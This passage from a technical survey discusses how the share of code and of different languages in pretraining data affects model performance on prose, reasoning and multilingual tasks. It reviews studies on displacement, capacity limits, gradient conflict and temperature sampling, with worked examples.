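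The losses on the other tasks are less certain. Petty and colleagues tested their models on BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 tasks, and looked for tasks on which accuracy fell as the share of code rose. Some tasks would show a decline by chance, so they shuffled the code shares at random, recalculated the slope of accuracy against code share for each task, and compared these slopes with the real ones. For multiple-choice tasks under a fixed budget, the real slopes varied more than chance would predict, and the top quarter were higher than in the shuffled data. Neither the average nor the bottom quarter differed significantly. Code therefore seems to help some tasks a good deal, while the evidence that it harms others is weaker.

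### Everyday scenes and passages from novels

Two common benchmarks are a little closer to narrative. In HellaSwag, the model reads a description of an everyday activity and chooses the most plausible continuation. In Lambada, it predicts the last word of a passage from a novel, and the right word usually depends on more than the final sentence.

Liu and colleagues compared 92 released models and found that those trained on a larger share of code scored lower on both. Scores on language tests were lower once code exceeded about 20 to 25 per cent of the data. Adding information about a model's data and design to its size and training length improved predictions most for Lambada, where the average error fell from 9.5 to 6.9 points. But code was only one of many features, and the comparison is correlational.

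Their own training runs with 460-million-parameter models point to similar shares. About 8 per cent code gave the best results on language tests alone, and 15 to 25 per cent gave the best balance between language and programming. These models trained on 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the number their learning-rate schedule was designed for, so the results come from a very early stage of training.

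Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, seem to find a much stronger effect. They trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures and report a correlation of −0.94 between the share of code and HellaSwag accuracy at the larger size. In a figure caption, however, −0.94 is the value for the smaller size and −0.80 the value for the larger. They suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world.

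The mixtures do not isolate code, though. There were three sets of proportions, each of which the experimenters used with three different collections of web text:

| Web text | Code | Curated text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 25% | 10% |
| 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 25% | 45% | 30% |

As code and curated text each rose by 20 points, web text fell by 40, more than 60 per cent of its original share. Because each share changes in equal steps, any score that has a correlation of −0.94 with code must also have one of −0.94 with curated text and +0.94 with web text. The correlation therefore can't show whether code harms performance on HellaSwag or models need web text to do well on it. The second explanation is at least as plausible, since web pages are full of everyday scenes. The correlation also doesn't measure how many points of accuracy a model would lose.

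Fan and colleagues report that, at 1 billion parameters, the share of code in the training data has a correlation of +0.51 with scores on a social reasoning test about people's motives and feelings. With nine mixtures, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so this is only a hint that code might help. It does not show that a model trained on more code writes more convincing characters.

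They gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and tested it again. HellaSwag scores before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.99 across the nine mixtures, at both model sizes. Fine-tuning left the ranking of the mixtures on that test almost unchanged, so a team should not assume that fine-tuning will hide a weakness left by pretraining in the finished assistant.

### What happened when pure code was removed

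Zhao and colleagues asked a narrower question than the other studies. They removed pure code but kept mixed code and text, so their experiment measures what program files add to data that already contains notebooks, tutorials and worked problems. Their main model was a mixture-of-experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. They repeated the comparison with two smaller such models and with two ordinary models of 1 billion and 5 billion parameters.

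With pure code included, the main model scored 2.39 per cent lower on HellaSwag and 14.38 per cent lower on mathematics on average. The average conceals very uneven results:

| Benchmark | Main model, change with pure code | The four other models with pure code |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% | Higher in one, lower in three |
| CMath (Chinese school mathematics) | −3% | Higher in one, lower in three |
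| MATH (competition problems) | −22.64% | Lower in all four |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | −47.16% | Higher in all four |
| Minerva-Math (difficult mathematics) | −71.53% | Higher in two, lower in two |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | −2.39% | Lower in all four |

The small loss on HellaSwag is more reliable than the large losses in mathematics because it appeared in every model, at 1.2 to 1.7 points in the four smaller ones. On olympiad problems, pure code cut the main model's score nearly in half but raised the scores of all four smaller models. In those four, a plain average of the mathematics benchmarks is only 3 to 6 per cent lower with pure code, much less than the 14.38 per cent drop.

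Much of the loss in mathematics could have come from code displacing mathematical data, because the model without pure code trained on more mathematics. If pure code had made up 20 per cent of the mixture, for example, removing it would have given the model 25 per cent more mathematics. Zhao and colleagues accept that training on more code leaves less of the budget for mathematics.

The often-quoted figure of 10 trillion tokens is the size of the corpus, not the length of the training runs. The training details list 24,000 steps of 2,048 sequences each, which would come to about 400 billion tokens if each sequence held 8,192 tokens.

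Removing pure code from the training data lowered the 5-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a standard test of short Python functions, from 48.8 to 25.0 per cent. The model still solved a quarter of the problems, which suggests that mixed code and text teaches a fair amount of programming by itself.

### Does the definition of code explain the disagreement?

Zhao and colleagues argue that their results conflict with earlier ones because earlier researchers defined code more broadly. Aryabumi and colleagues, for example, counted markup as code, and markup contains a lot of ordinary prose. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the gains in reasoning came from explanations and worked steps that were classified as code, and program files contributed little.

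Some of the evidence supports this. In the models trained entirely on code, replacing some program files with markup, or with notebooks and discussions, improved reasoning. Zhao and colleagues also tested structure without code. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary text, used it to find the most code-like documents in their mathematics collection, and increased those documents' share of the mathematics data without changing the overall share of mathematics. The average mathematics score rose by 17.56 per cent, while programming scores fell by about 1 per cent. Documents laid out in explicit steps can apparently help with hard problems even when they contain no code. However, scores on the easier school problems fell, and the selected documents also differed from the rest in other ways, including length.

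Other results are harder to fit with this explanation. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on code alone for its first 200 billion tokens, using 80 per cent program files and only 20 per cent markup. After a further 200 billion tokens of mostly text, it scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than the text-only model. When they replaced a tenth of the program files in the training data of an all-code model with synthetic Python problems, reasoning scores rose by 9 per cent, more than with markup or discussions. This last result is ambiguous because the problems may include English descriptions. Petty and colleagues also found gains in arithmetic and logical notation with files from GitHub, although the files still contained programmers' comments.

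The experiments differ in two other ways that could matter as much as the definition. The comparison model in the study by Zhao and colleagues was still trained on mixed code and text, whereas the text-only models in the other controlled experiments were trained on almost no code. If a model gets most of the benefit from its first few billion tokens of code, adding program files after that would help little, however pure they were. The code also displaced different text. Petty and colleagues took tokens from general web pages, which contain little mathematics, while Zhao and colleagues took some from a dedicated mathematics collection.

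The definition of code is therefore a reasonable but incomplete explanation. To test it properly, researchers would train four models on the same ordinary text, adding no code to the first, pure code to the second, mixed code and text to the third, and both to the fourth. None of these groups did this. Zhao and colleagues claim that mixed code and text produced the earlier gains, but this is an inference because they never removed it.

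### The studies compared

| Study | Design | Model size | Share of code | Results outside programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Code added to text, with no allowance for longer training | 2.6 billion | None, or about a third | Small gains on four reasoning tests |
| Aryabumi and colleagues | Fixed budget | 470 million and 2.8 billion | 0 to 100% | Reasoning best at 25%; knowledge falls throughout when the share is constant |
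| Petty and colleagues | Fixed budget and fixed text | 374 million | 0 to 90%, and 0 to 50% | Gains in arithmetic and logical notation; losses in syntax, word formation and knowledge |
| Liu and colleagues | Comparison of released models, plus short training runs | Up to 110 billion; 460 million in the training runs | Varied | About 8% best for language alone, 15 to 25% for language and programming together |
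| Fan and colleagues | Code and curated text replace web text | 240 million and 1 billion | 25, 35 and 45% | HellaSwag falls; weak signs of better social reasoning |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed budget, with and without pure code | 1 billion and 5 billion, plus three mixture-of-experts models | Not stated | Small, consistent loss on HellaSwag; uneven losses in mathematics |

### Which share for which aim

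The best share depends on how much the developer values programming and whether the training run can be extended. These ranges are a reasonable starting point for a fixed budget:

| Main aim | Share of code | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with little need for programming | 5 to 10% | Low: it rests mainly on one set of short runs, and none of the studies measured fiction |
| A general assistant | 15 to 25% | Moderate for reasoning benchmarks, low for prose |
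| Programming above all | 35% or more | High that programming improves, moderate that factual recall gets worse, low for prose |

Within any of these ranges, a team that cares about prose should include a good amount of documents that mix code and text, which seem less likely than program files to harm the model's language. It should also decide which text the code will replace. Cutting repetitive web pages is probably safer than shrinking every source in proportion. If the team needs a large share of code, it can train on most of the code early and finish on mostly text, as in the recipe that gave Aryabumi and colleagues their best language results.

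For the team that went from 15 to 40 per cent code, 25 per cent would be safer if the run has to stay at 1 trillion tokens. If the team needs 40 per cent, extending the run would remove displacement as a cause of worse stories, though the fixed-text results on syntax leave open the possibility that code might still interfere.

All of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones. The largest model of stated size in the controlled experiments has 5 billion parameters, while Nemotron-4 340B has 68 times as many. Aryabumi and colleagues trained each model on at most 440 billion tokens, and Beam was trained on more than 50 times as many. Liu and colleagues compared released models with up to 110 billion parameters, but their comparison shows only correlations.

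The effect of code can also change direction with model size. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, Fan and colleagues found a correlation with code of +0.12 at 240 million parameters and −0.68 at 1 billion. The team should therefore run its own test at 15, 25 and 40 per cent code before settling on a share for a large model.

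## Why one domain can help or harm another

Displacement explains many of the losses in a fixed-budget test. But Petty and colleagues found that models given extra code on top of the same text improved at arithmetic and got worse at rewriting sentences, which displacement cannot explain. A model might apply a computation it learned in one domain to another, or it might lack the capacity to learn both well. Training on two domains might push the same weights in opposite directions, or a larger share of one kind of document might change what the model writes by default. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, and each would produce different evidence in a training run.

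### Shared computation

To predict the next token of a program, a model often has to track the value of a variable that last changed hundreds of tokens earlier. It also has to track which brackets and blocks are still open. Fiction requires similar tracking. If a character hides a letter in a drawer and her brother later moves it to his coat, a model continuing the scene has to keep track of where the letter is. If a model learns to track such changes from code and uses the same computation for prose, training it on more code could make its stories more consistent.

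Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested this kind of tracking in plain English. Each problem listed the contents of seven boxes and then up to 12 changes, such as moving a map from Box 6 to Box 2, and the model had to state what each box now held. They compared released models with versions that the models' developers had trained further on code. The code versions of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did better on boxes whose contents had changed. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained little, and neither version of it beat random guessing on those boxes.

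The code versions had also trained for longer, on about 500 billion extra tokens for Llama 2 and 2 trillion for DeepSeek. No comparison model trained on the same amount of extra prose, so longer training could explain some or all of the gain. Further training on mathematics brought little or no gain, which is weak evidence that longer training isn't the whole explanation, but the mathematics collections were smaller (120 billion tokens for DeepSeek).

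Artificial languages allow a cleaner test because they contain no facts, explanations or programmers' comments. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained models on strings of brackets before training them on web text. In the most useful of these languages, every opening bracket has a partner, but pairs may cross, as in ([)]. After about 30 million tokens of brackets, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the same loss on web text that took 1.63 billion without them. Starting with random strings instead made the later loss worse. The matching rule itself mattered, because strings with the same short-range statistics but without the rule helped less.

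The researchers then checked whether the model was reusing what it had learned from brackets. They looked at its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and identified the half that best preserved its performance on brackets. After training the model on web text, they switched off the other half. The model predicted text and judged grammar better with the remaining heads than with a random half. This is direct evidence that components formed on one kind of data can go on working for another.

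Past a certain point, more training on brackets made the model worse at English, and even the best amount lowered scores on some grammar tests. The amount may partly explain why brackets improved grammar overall while code harmed performance on Petty and colleagues' sentence-rewriting task. The brackets came first and made up less than 3 per cent of the tokens, while code sometimes made up half of the data or more.

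Even a small amount of data from another domain can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences produced by simple algorithms, such as lists with the duplicates removed. After 2.1 million tokens of these, a model reached the same loss with only 55 per cent of the usual web text. In tests on artificial tasks, shuffling the sequences removed the benefit. The gains persisted in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

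The same experiments suggest that training on structured data can help code and prose through partly different components. When Jiang and colleagues kept only part of what the model had learned from the sequences, the attention layers were more useful for pure code, while the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, were more useful for ordinary text.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the pretraining documents that influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They took 5 million pretraining documents and estimated, for each of 80 questions per model, how much the probability of the model's answer would change if a given document had slightly more weight in training.

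The 500 most influential documents for a factual question included the answer in 55 per cent of cases for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For mathematical questions, the most influential documents almost never included the answer, but they often showed how to solve that type of problem. For questions about the slope of a line, they included formulas and short programs that calculate slopes. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others.

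Code was over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful documents for reasoning. Question-and-answer pages from StackExchange appeared among the most helpful about ten times as often as their share of the data would predict, and other code sources about twice as often. The study covered three simple types of mathematics problem and a sample of the training data, and a document's influence was similar only across questions of the same type. It shows that a model can learn a method from code and apply it in a written answer, but a written answer to a mathematics problem is much closer to code than fiction is.

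Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, tested which property of code is useful. They fine-tuned models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on altered versions of the same programming answers. Damaging the code's structure generally hurt performance more than damaging its meaning, and pseudocode or flowcharts could work as well as real programs. The pattern was clearest on mathematics and programming tasks, so it is weaker evidence about prose.

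The team with the larger code share could test for shared computation directly, using passages in which the next word depends on where a character or object was last seen and similar passages in which it does not. If adding code to the training text improves the model mainly on the first set, and adding the same code with its lines shuffled helps much less, the model is probably reusing what it learned from the structure of programs.

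### Limited capacity

A model has a limited number of weights, and training tends to use them in whatever way reduces the average loss most. A rare domain contributes little to that average, so a small model may learn almost nothing from it, even after training on it many times.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested how many biographical details the models could recall. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the details when biographies made up 30 per cent of the mixture, but about 80 per cent of them when the share was 40 per cent. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a smaller set of biographies, recalled almost none at shares up to 25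 per cent. Extending its training at a 20 per cent share, to about 3,000 passes over each biography, barely improved its recall.

The researchers compare the model to someone filling a knapsack of fixed size with the most valuable items. Each extra unit of capacity can go to biographies or to web text, and biographies are worth learning only when:

**share of biographies × loss saved on biographies > share of web text × loss saved on web text**

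Suppose one more unit of capacity would reduce the loss on biographies by 10 points. In a small model, the same unit would reduce the loss on web text by 2 points. In a larger model, which has already learned the common patterns of web text, it would save only 0.5. With these invented numbers, the choice looks like this:

| Model | Share of biographies | Saving if used for biographies | Saving if used for web text | Better use |
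|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 1.0 | 1.8 | Web text |
| Small | 20% | 2.0 | 1.6 | Biographies |
| Larger | 10% | 1.0 | 0.45 | Biographies |

The change is abrupt because the biographies are all equally common and unrelated to one another, so they all become worth storing at the same point. One result supports this explanation. A 410-million-parameter model that had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies recalled about 37 per cent of the details when the researchers removed half of the biographies, because each remaining one appeared more often.

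The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact falls in inverse proportion to the model's size raised to a power, which Gu and colleagues predicted to be 1.283 and measured as 1.152. By the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Released Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models show a similar trend, in that larger ones can generally answer questions about more obscure Wikipedia subjects.

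Real domains are more varied than a set of invented biographies, and each fact or skill has its own threshold, so a model is unlikely to stop learning a whole domain at a single point. Fiction also shares much with other text, including grammar, dialogue and everyday events. If books fall from 5 to 3.5 per cent of the mixture, a model should still learn how dialogue works, but it might fail to learn a rare genre or the style of a little-known author. This is an inference, because the experiments tested facts and simple calculations, not style.

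Limited capacity can also cause harm when code is added without removing any text, because the code lowers the share of books and the threshold depends on that share. Petty and colleagues found that general knowledge fell in such a test, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

Two further runs would help to distinguish limited capacity from displacement. If the model was trained on too little fiction, training it for longer on the same mixture should repair most of the damage. If it lacks capacity, longer training should help little, while a larger model trained on that mixture should recover much of the lost performance.

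### Conflicting gradients

After each batch of text, the training program calculates a *gradient*, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Two domains have conflicting gradients when a small adjustment that lowers the loss on one raises it on the other.

In a model with only two weights, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0, suppose the loss on fiction is (*a* − 1)² + (*b* − 1)² and the loss on code is (*a* − 1)² + (*b* + 2)². Both losses fall as *a* rises toward 1, but fiction needs a higher *b* and code a lower one. The starting gradient is (−2, −2) for fiction and (−2, 4) for code. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 − 8 = −4, and a negative total means that the gradients conflict.

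The table shows the result of one step that reduces the loss on code by moving each weight by a tenth of its gradient. In the second row, the loss on code is lowest at *b* = −0.5 instead of −2, so the best values of *b* for the two domains are closer together.

| Value of *b* that is best for code | Total for the two gradients | Loss on code | Loss on fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 5.00 → 3.20 | 2.00 → 2.60 |
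| −0.5 | +2 | 1.25 → 0.80 | 2.00 → 1.85 |

In the second case, training on code improves fiction even though *b* moves the wrong way, because the shared gain from *a* is larger than the loss from *b*. Transfer and interference can therefore occur in the same step.

Conflicts between kinds of text appear to be rare in pretraining. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the gradients from different kinds of text aligned, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on six languages, the value seldom fell below −0.1. In a 750-million-parameter model trained on six domains of English text, it was mostly positive. The researchers note that conflicts are more common in small models. A likely reason is that a larger model has enough weights to treat two domains differently where they conflict.

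None of those domains was code, so the results don't rule out a conflict between code and fiction. *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, suggests that conflicting gradients explain why a model that improves in mathematics, code or science can get worse in another of the three. But that part of the report is a theoretical argument, and displacement or limited capacity could produce the same pattern.

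A team can check its own training run for conflict between code and fiction by setting aside a fixed sample of each. At several saved checkpoints, it would compute the gradient on each sample and measure the cosine similarity between the two. A single negative value is weak evidence, because gradients from small samples are noisy and a later step may undo the harm. Values that stay negative across checkpoints, together with higher loss on a fixed test set of novels, would be good evidence of interference.

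### What expert routing can show

Zhao and colleagues looked for competition between domains inside their main model, a mixture-of-experts. In this kind of model, a router chooses which subnetworks, or *experts*, process each token. The researchers recorded how often the router chose each of 64 experts while the model answered questions in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They then compared models trained with and without pure code, mathematics, or the code-like mathematics documents that had improved scores on hard problems.

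Removing pure code strongly changed the routing on programming questions, and removing mathematics did the same on mathematics questions. Removing code also changed part of the routing on mathematics questions, which the researchers consider consistent with a link between the two domains. Removing the code-like mathematics documents had a smaller and more scattered effect.

These results show that the mixture affects how a model routes tokens to its experts, but not that code and mathematics competed for the same experts or that the change in routing changed any scores. The models were writing their own answers during the measurement, so a model trained without code would have written different programs, and its router would have received different tokens. The researchers also report no comparison between two models trained on identical data with different seeds, so it is unclear how much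 of the difference would have appeared even with the same mixture.

A model's internal divisions could differ greatly from human categories such as "code" and "fiction". *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) reports that different models answering the same question overlap in their experts by about 60 per cent, no more than they do on different questions. The paper argues that routing follows the similarity of the model's internal representations, which need not match human categories. *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that a single expert typically handles many unrelated narrow topics, although these are more closely related than a random selection would be. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that models use across domains.

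Experts can still have specific functions, but finding them requires changing the experts and observing the effect. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that researchers could steer a model's output by acting on individual experts, though these were much simpler than ordinary ones. To test whether code and fiction compete for experts, a team could add code to the training data, then switch off the experts whose use changed most. If this harmed fiction more than switching off randomly chosen experts that were used equally often, the experts whose use changed most would matter for fiction. The team would still need to show that training on code had made those experts worse at fiction.

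### Default style and ability

A model might write flatter stories because it has become worse at fiction, or because it now defaults to a plain, structured style. The second problem would be much easier to fix, since a clearer prompt might be enough.

A base model receives no label that identifies a document as a novel or a manual. It has to infer this from the text so far, because the kind of document affects which token is likely to come next. An ideal predictor would combine how common each kind of document is in the training data with how well each kind fits the text so far.

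**odds of fiction against code = (share of fiction ÷ share of code) × (frequency of the opening in fiction ÷ its frequency in code)**

In the team's mixture, books fell from 5 to 3.5 per cent as code rose from 15 to 40 per cent. For simplicity, this example treats all the books as fiction and ignores every other source. One opening might be equally common in code and fiction documents, while another might be 10,000 times more common in fiction than in code.

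| Opening | Chance of code before | Chance of code after |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common in both | 75% | 92% |
| 10,000 times more common in fiction | 0.03% | 0.11% |

The larger share of code noticeably changes what the model predicts after the neutral opening, but after the clearly fictional one, the model should predict fiction with either share. This suggests that a larger share of code, or of other terse and structured text, would change a model's default style more than its ability to write fiction when the prompt clearly calls for it.

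This is a hypothesis. Real models only approximate an ideal predictor, and a request for "a story" leaves open choices such as sentence length, how dense the description is and how much to explain. A change in the training mixture might affect those choices even when the model correctly identifies the task as fiction.

The closest evidence comes from *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026), which gave 16 models openings with no topic, such as "Let's break this down," and left out the formatting that normally marks a user's request. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of cases and mathematics in 24.6 per cent. Meta's Llama models wrote literary text more often than anything else, in 9.1 per cent of cases. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models write anything, and some wrote essays, fiction or poetry more often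 than others.

These defaults were a poor guide to ability. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2 per cent of cases, yet Kwon and Zou note that it does not necessarily do worse than the other models on legal benchmarks. They suggest that an explicit task elicits knowledge that a neutral opening does not. When given the same openings in the usual chat format, models often asked what the user wanted, so the defaults also depend on the prompt's format.

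*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) argues that pretraining makes unusual wording and subtle emotions less likely because it rewards a model for predicting common continuations, and that instruction tuning lets a user specify a style. That would explain why a vague request tends to produce conventional prose, but the argument is not specific to code.

None of these works varied the share of code and measured its effect on default style and on fiction separately. The models that Kwon and Zou compared also differed in their post-training, which can change default style by itself, for instance by penalising long answers.

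The team could still test whether more code makes a model worse at fiction or only changes the kind of text it expects by default. They would take base models trained with 15 and 40 per cent code, ideally with the same amount of ordinary text, and measure the loss on unseen novels separately for the first hundred tokens and for later passages. If only the default has changed, the model with more code should do worse mainly at the start, before it has enough context to recognise a novel. If it has become worse at fiction, the gap should persist thousands of tokens into the book.

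## Choosing the share of each language

Adding a language to a model's training data raises much the same problem as adding code. The new language takes training tokens and capacity from the others, but it may also teach the model something useful for them. Suppose the team with the programming assistant now wants it to work in Polish and Icelandic. The assistant's English might get worse, and its Polish might read like translated English.

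The first risk seems fairly small, because in controlled experiments English performance drops little when the number of English tokens stays the same and the model is large enough. The second risk is real, but nobody has measured how much of it comes from the share of English in the training data.

### The curse of multilinguality

In a model of fixed size, adding languages improves performance at first, especially for languages with little text, but beyond some point it makes performance worse. Alexis Conneau and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, the *curse of multilinguality*, in 2020.

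The term "curse of multilinguality" covers both displacement, where each language gets fewer tokens, and competition between languages for the same weights. Many experiments mix the two. In *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), models that convert informal spellings into standard ones worked best with only two or three languages, whether or not the total amount of data was capped. However, the design can't separate limited capacity from interference or from reduced training on each language. A fixed-text test, which keeps the amount of text in a given language constant, at least rules out displacement.

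### Which languages help each other

In *ATLAS*, the largest study of this kind, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer between two languages, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of one target language and recorded its loss. They then trained a second model on equal amounts of the target language and a partner language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss.

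**transfer score = (84 billion − tokens the two-language model needed) ÷ 42 billion**

A two-language model that needs 84 billion tokens has trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language, as many as the single-language model. Its score is 0, so the partner language neither helped nor harmed. A model that needs only 63 billion tokens scores 0.5, so the partner helped. A negative score indicates interference, because the model needed more of the target language than the single-language model did.

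The typical partner language interferes a little, at least in a model of this size. The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a writing system and −0.39 for pairs that don't. At −0.23, the model needs about 47 billion tokens of the target language instead of 42 billion, and at −0.39 it needs about 50 billion. Close relatives did much better, and Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 target languages, and French for 16.

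One language often helps another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B had almost no correlation with how much B helped A, although French and Spanish helped each other about equally. English benefits less from other languages than they benefit from English.

Longpre and colleagues measured fewer than 100 language pairs directly and estimated the others from how a multilingual model changed when they trained it further on one language. The score for an unusual pair is therefore a rough guide. Interference was also weaker in larger models, so these scores probably overstate the harm in a large model.

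### The cost of adding languages

In another set of runs, Longpre and colleagues trained models on 4 to 50 languages, with equal shares for each, and fitted a formula to the results:

**loss on one language = floor + A × K^0.11 ÷ N^α + B × K^−0.04 ÷ D^β**

Here K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model reads in the language under test. The floor is the loss that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the runs. The middle term is the loss due to limited capacity, and the last is due to limited data.

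If a team quadruples the number of languages but keeps the model's size and the tokens per language the same, the capacity term grows by about 16 per cent, because 4^0.11 is 1.16. The data term shrinks by about 5 per cent, because the other languages make up for some missing text. The net effect depends on which term is larger, so extra languages should hurt a small model trained on plenty of text but could help a large model trained on little.

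A newer experiment found this reversal within single training runs. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 12 languages with models trained on 200. It tested both on the same 12 languages and matched the number of tokens per language. In models that used about 590 million parameters per token, the 200-language version was ahead early in training and fell behind later.

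They also found that extra capacity prevents most of the harm from adding languages. Across four model sizes, going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss on the original 12 by an average of 0.080 in ordinary models and 0.014 in mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts. (These studies measure loss in natural-logarithm units, each worth about 1.44 bits.) The increase was 66 to 84 per cent smaller with the extra experts across the three random seeds they tried. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, however, the extra experts helped the 200-language models less than the 12-language ones.

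*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meaning needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, which supports the view that the curse is not inevitable. It still finds a curse in real models that depends on their data and computing budget.

The formula also estimates that supporting four times as many languages without any loss in performance would require a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many training tokens, or about 3.8 times as much computing. Each language would then need 32 per cent fewer tokens than before.

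An average can hide large differences between languages. Dag and colleagues took a model trained on 50 languages and expanded it to 200. With 1.92 times the original compute, the average loss on the first 50 returned to its original level, but 32 of those languages were still worse than before. All 50 recovered only with 2.32 times the original compute.

### Temperature sampling

Most developers don't give every language an equal share, because the amounts of available text differ so much. If they use each language in proportion to its text, small languages almost disappear. *Temperature sampling* is a compromise between the two:

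**share of a language = (its corpus size)^a ÷ the sum of (corpus size)^a over all languages**

The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1. At 1, each language's share is proportional to its amount of text, and at 0 all shares are equal. Papers often give the "temperature" instead, which is 1 divided by *a*. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, mBERT, an early multilingual model from Google, used a temperature of 1.43 (an exponent of 0.7), while XLM-R and mT5 used 3.33 (an exponent of 0.3).

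Suppose a team has 2,000 billion tokens of English, 100 billion of Polish and 2 billion of Icelandic, and will train on 1,000 billion tokens in total. Raising each corpus size, in billions, to the power of 0.3 gives 9.78, 3.98 and 1.23, which add up to 14.99. Icelandic gets 1.23/14.99, or 8.2 per cent, of the run. This is 82 billion tokens, so the model would train on the whole Icelandic corpus 41 times.

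| Exponent | English share | Polish share | Icelandic share | Passes over the Icelandic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 88.4% | 10.9% | 0.7% | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 26.6% | 8.2% | 41 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 167 |

Forty-one passes is far above the optimum that Sedova and colleagues found, which was at most 15 to 20. They also found that whether repetition becomes harmful depends on the number of passes, not on the share itself, so a share that is safe for Polish can be harmful for Icelandic.

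The formula doesn't include this limit, so the team has to add one. UniMax sets a maximum number of passes over each language's data and otherwise divides the tokens equally. With a maximum of 15, Icelandic would get 30 billion tokens, and English and Polish would get 485 billion each. This protects Icelandic from excessive repetition, but English gets only about half the tokens it would under proportional shares. UniMax is therefore better suited to a model meant to serve all its languages equally than to one used mostly in English.

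### When English keeps its tokens

ATLAS can't fully answer the team's question about English, because its runs with many languages gave each an equal share, so English made up only 2 per cent of the 50-language mixture. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) tested mixtures closer to those developers use. They trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters and separately varied the share of English and the number of other languages.

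In the first experiment, the researchers used 30 languages and raised the share of English from 0 to 100 per cent. With a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, performance in the other languages held steady until English reached about 40 per cent and got worse from about 50 per cent. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English on top, performance in those languages hardly changed, even at 60 per cent English. The harm under the fixed budget therefore came mostly from English displacing data in the other languages.

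The second experiment instead fixed the amount of English and varied the number of other languages from 25 to 400. Each 3-billion-parameter model was trained on 100 billion tokens, 40 billion of them English. The remaining 60 billion were divided among the other languages either in proportion to the available text or by temperature sampling with an exponent of about 0.3.

| Other languages | English loss, proportional shares | English loss, temperature sampling |
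|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

Adding languages in proportion to their amount of text did not worsen English performance, but this is not a demanding test, because most of them have so little text that they barely change the mixture. With temperature sampling, which gives these languages a meaningful share, English loss rose by 0.032, or about 1.2 per cent. The increase is small but probably real, because loss rose at every step. Scores on English benchmarks fell by about one point, which is within the margin of error.

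A reduction in English data can't explain the increase, because every model was trained on the same amount of English. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that the increase occurs because temperature sampling includes more low-quality text from rare languages and less text from languages related to English. Some of their other runs fit this explanation. In models trained on no English, loss on English fell as the share of widely used languages such as German and French rose.

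Training only on English for the first quarter of the run lowered the final loss on English, but only because the model read more English overall. The other languages ended up at about the same loss regardless of the order in which the languages were introduced, so changing the order doesn't make up for having too little text in a language.

English performance can drop more in smaller or less conventional models. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) covers models that read text as images. With a fixed amount of data per language, the multilingual model scored lower on English than an English-only one, but a larger multilingual model beat both. In ATLAS, English-only models needed more compute to reach a given loss when their tokenizer's vocabulary covered many languages.

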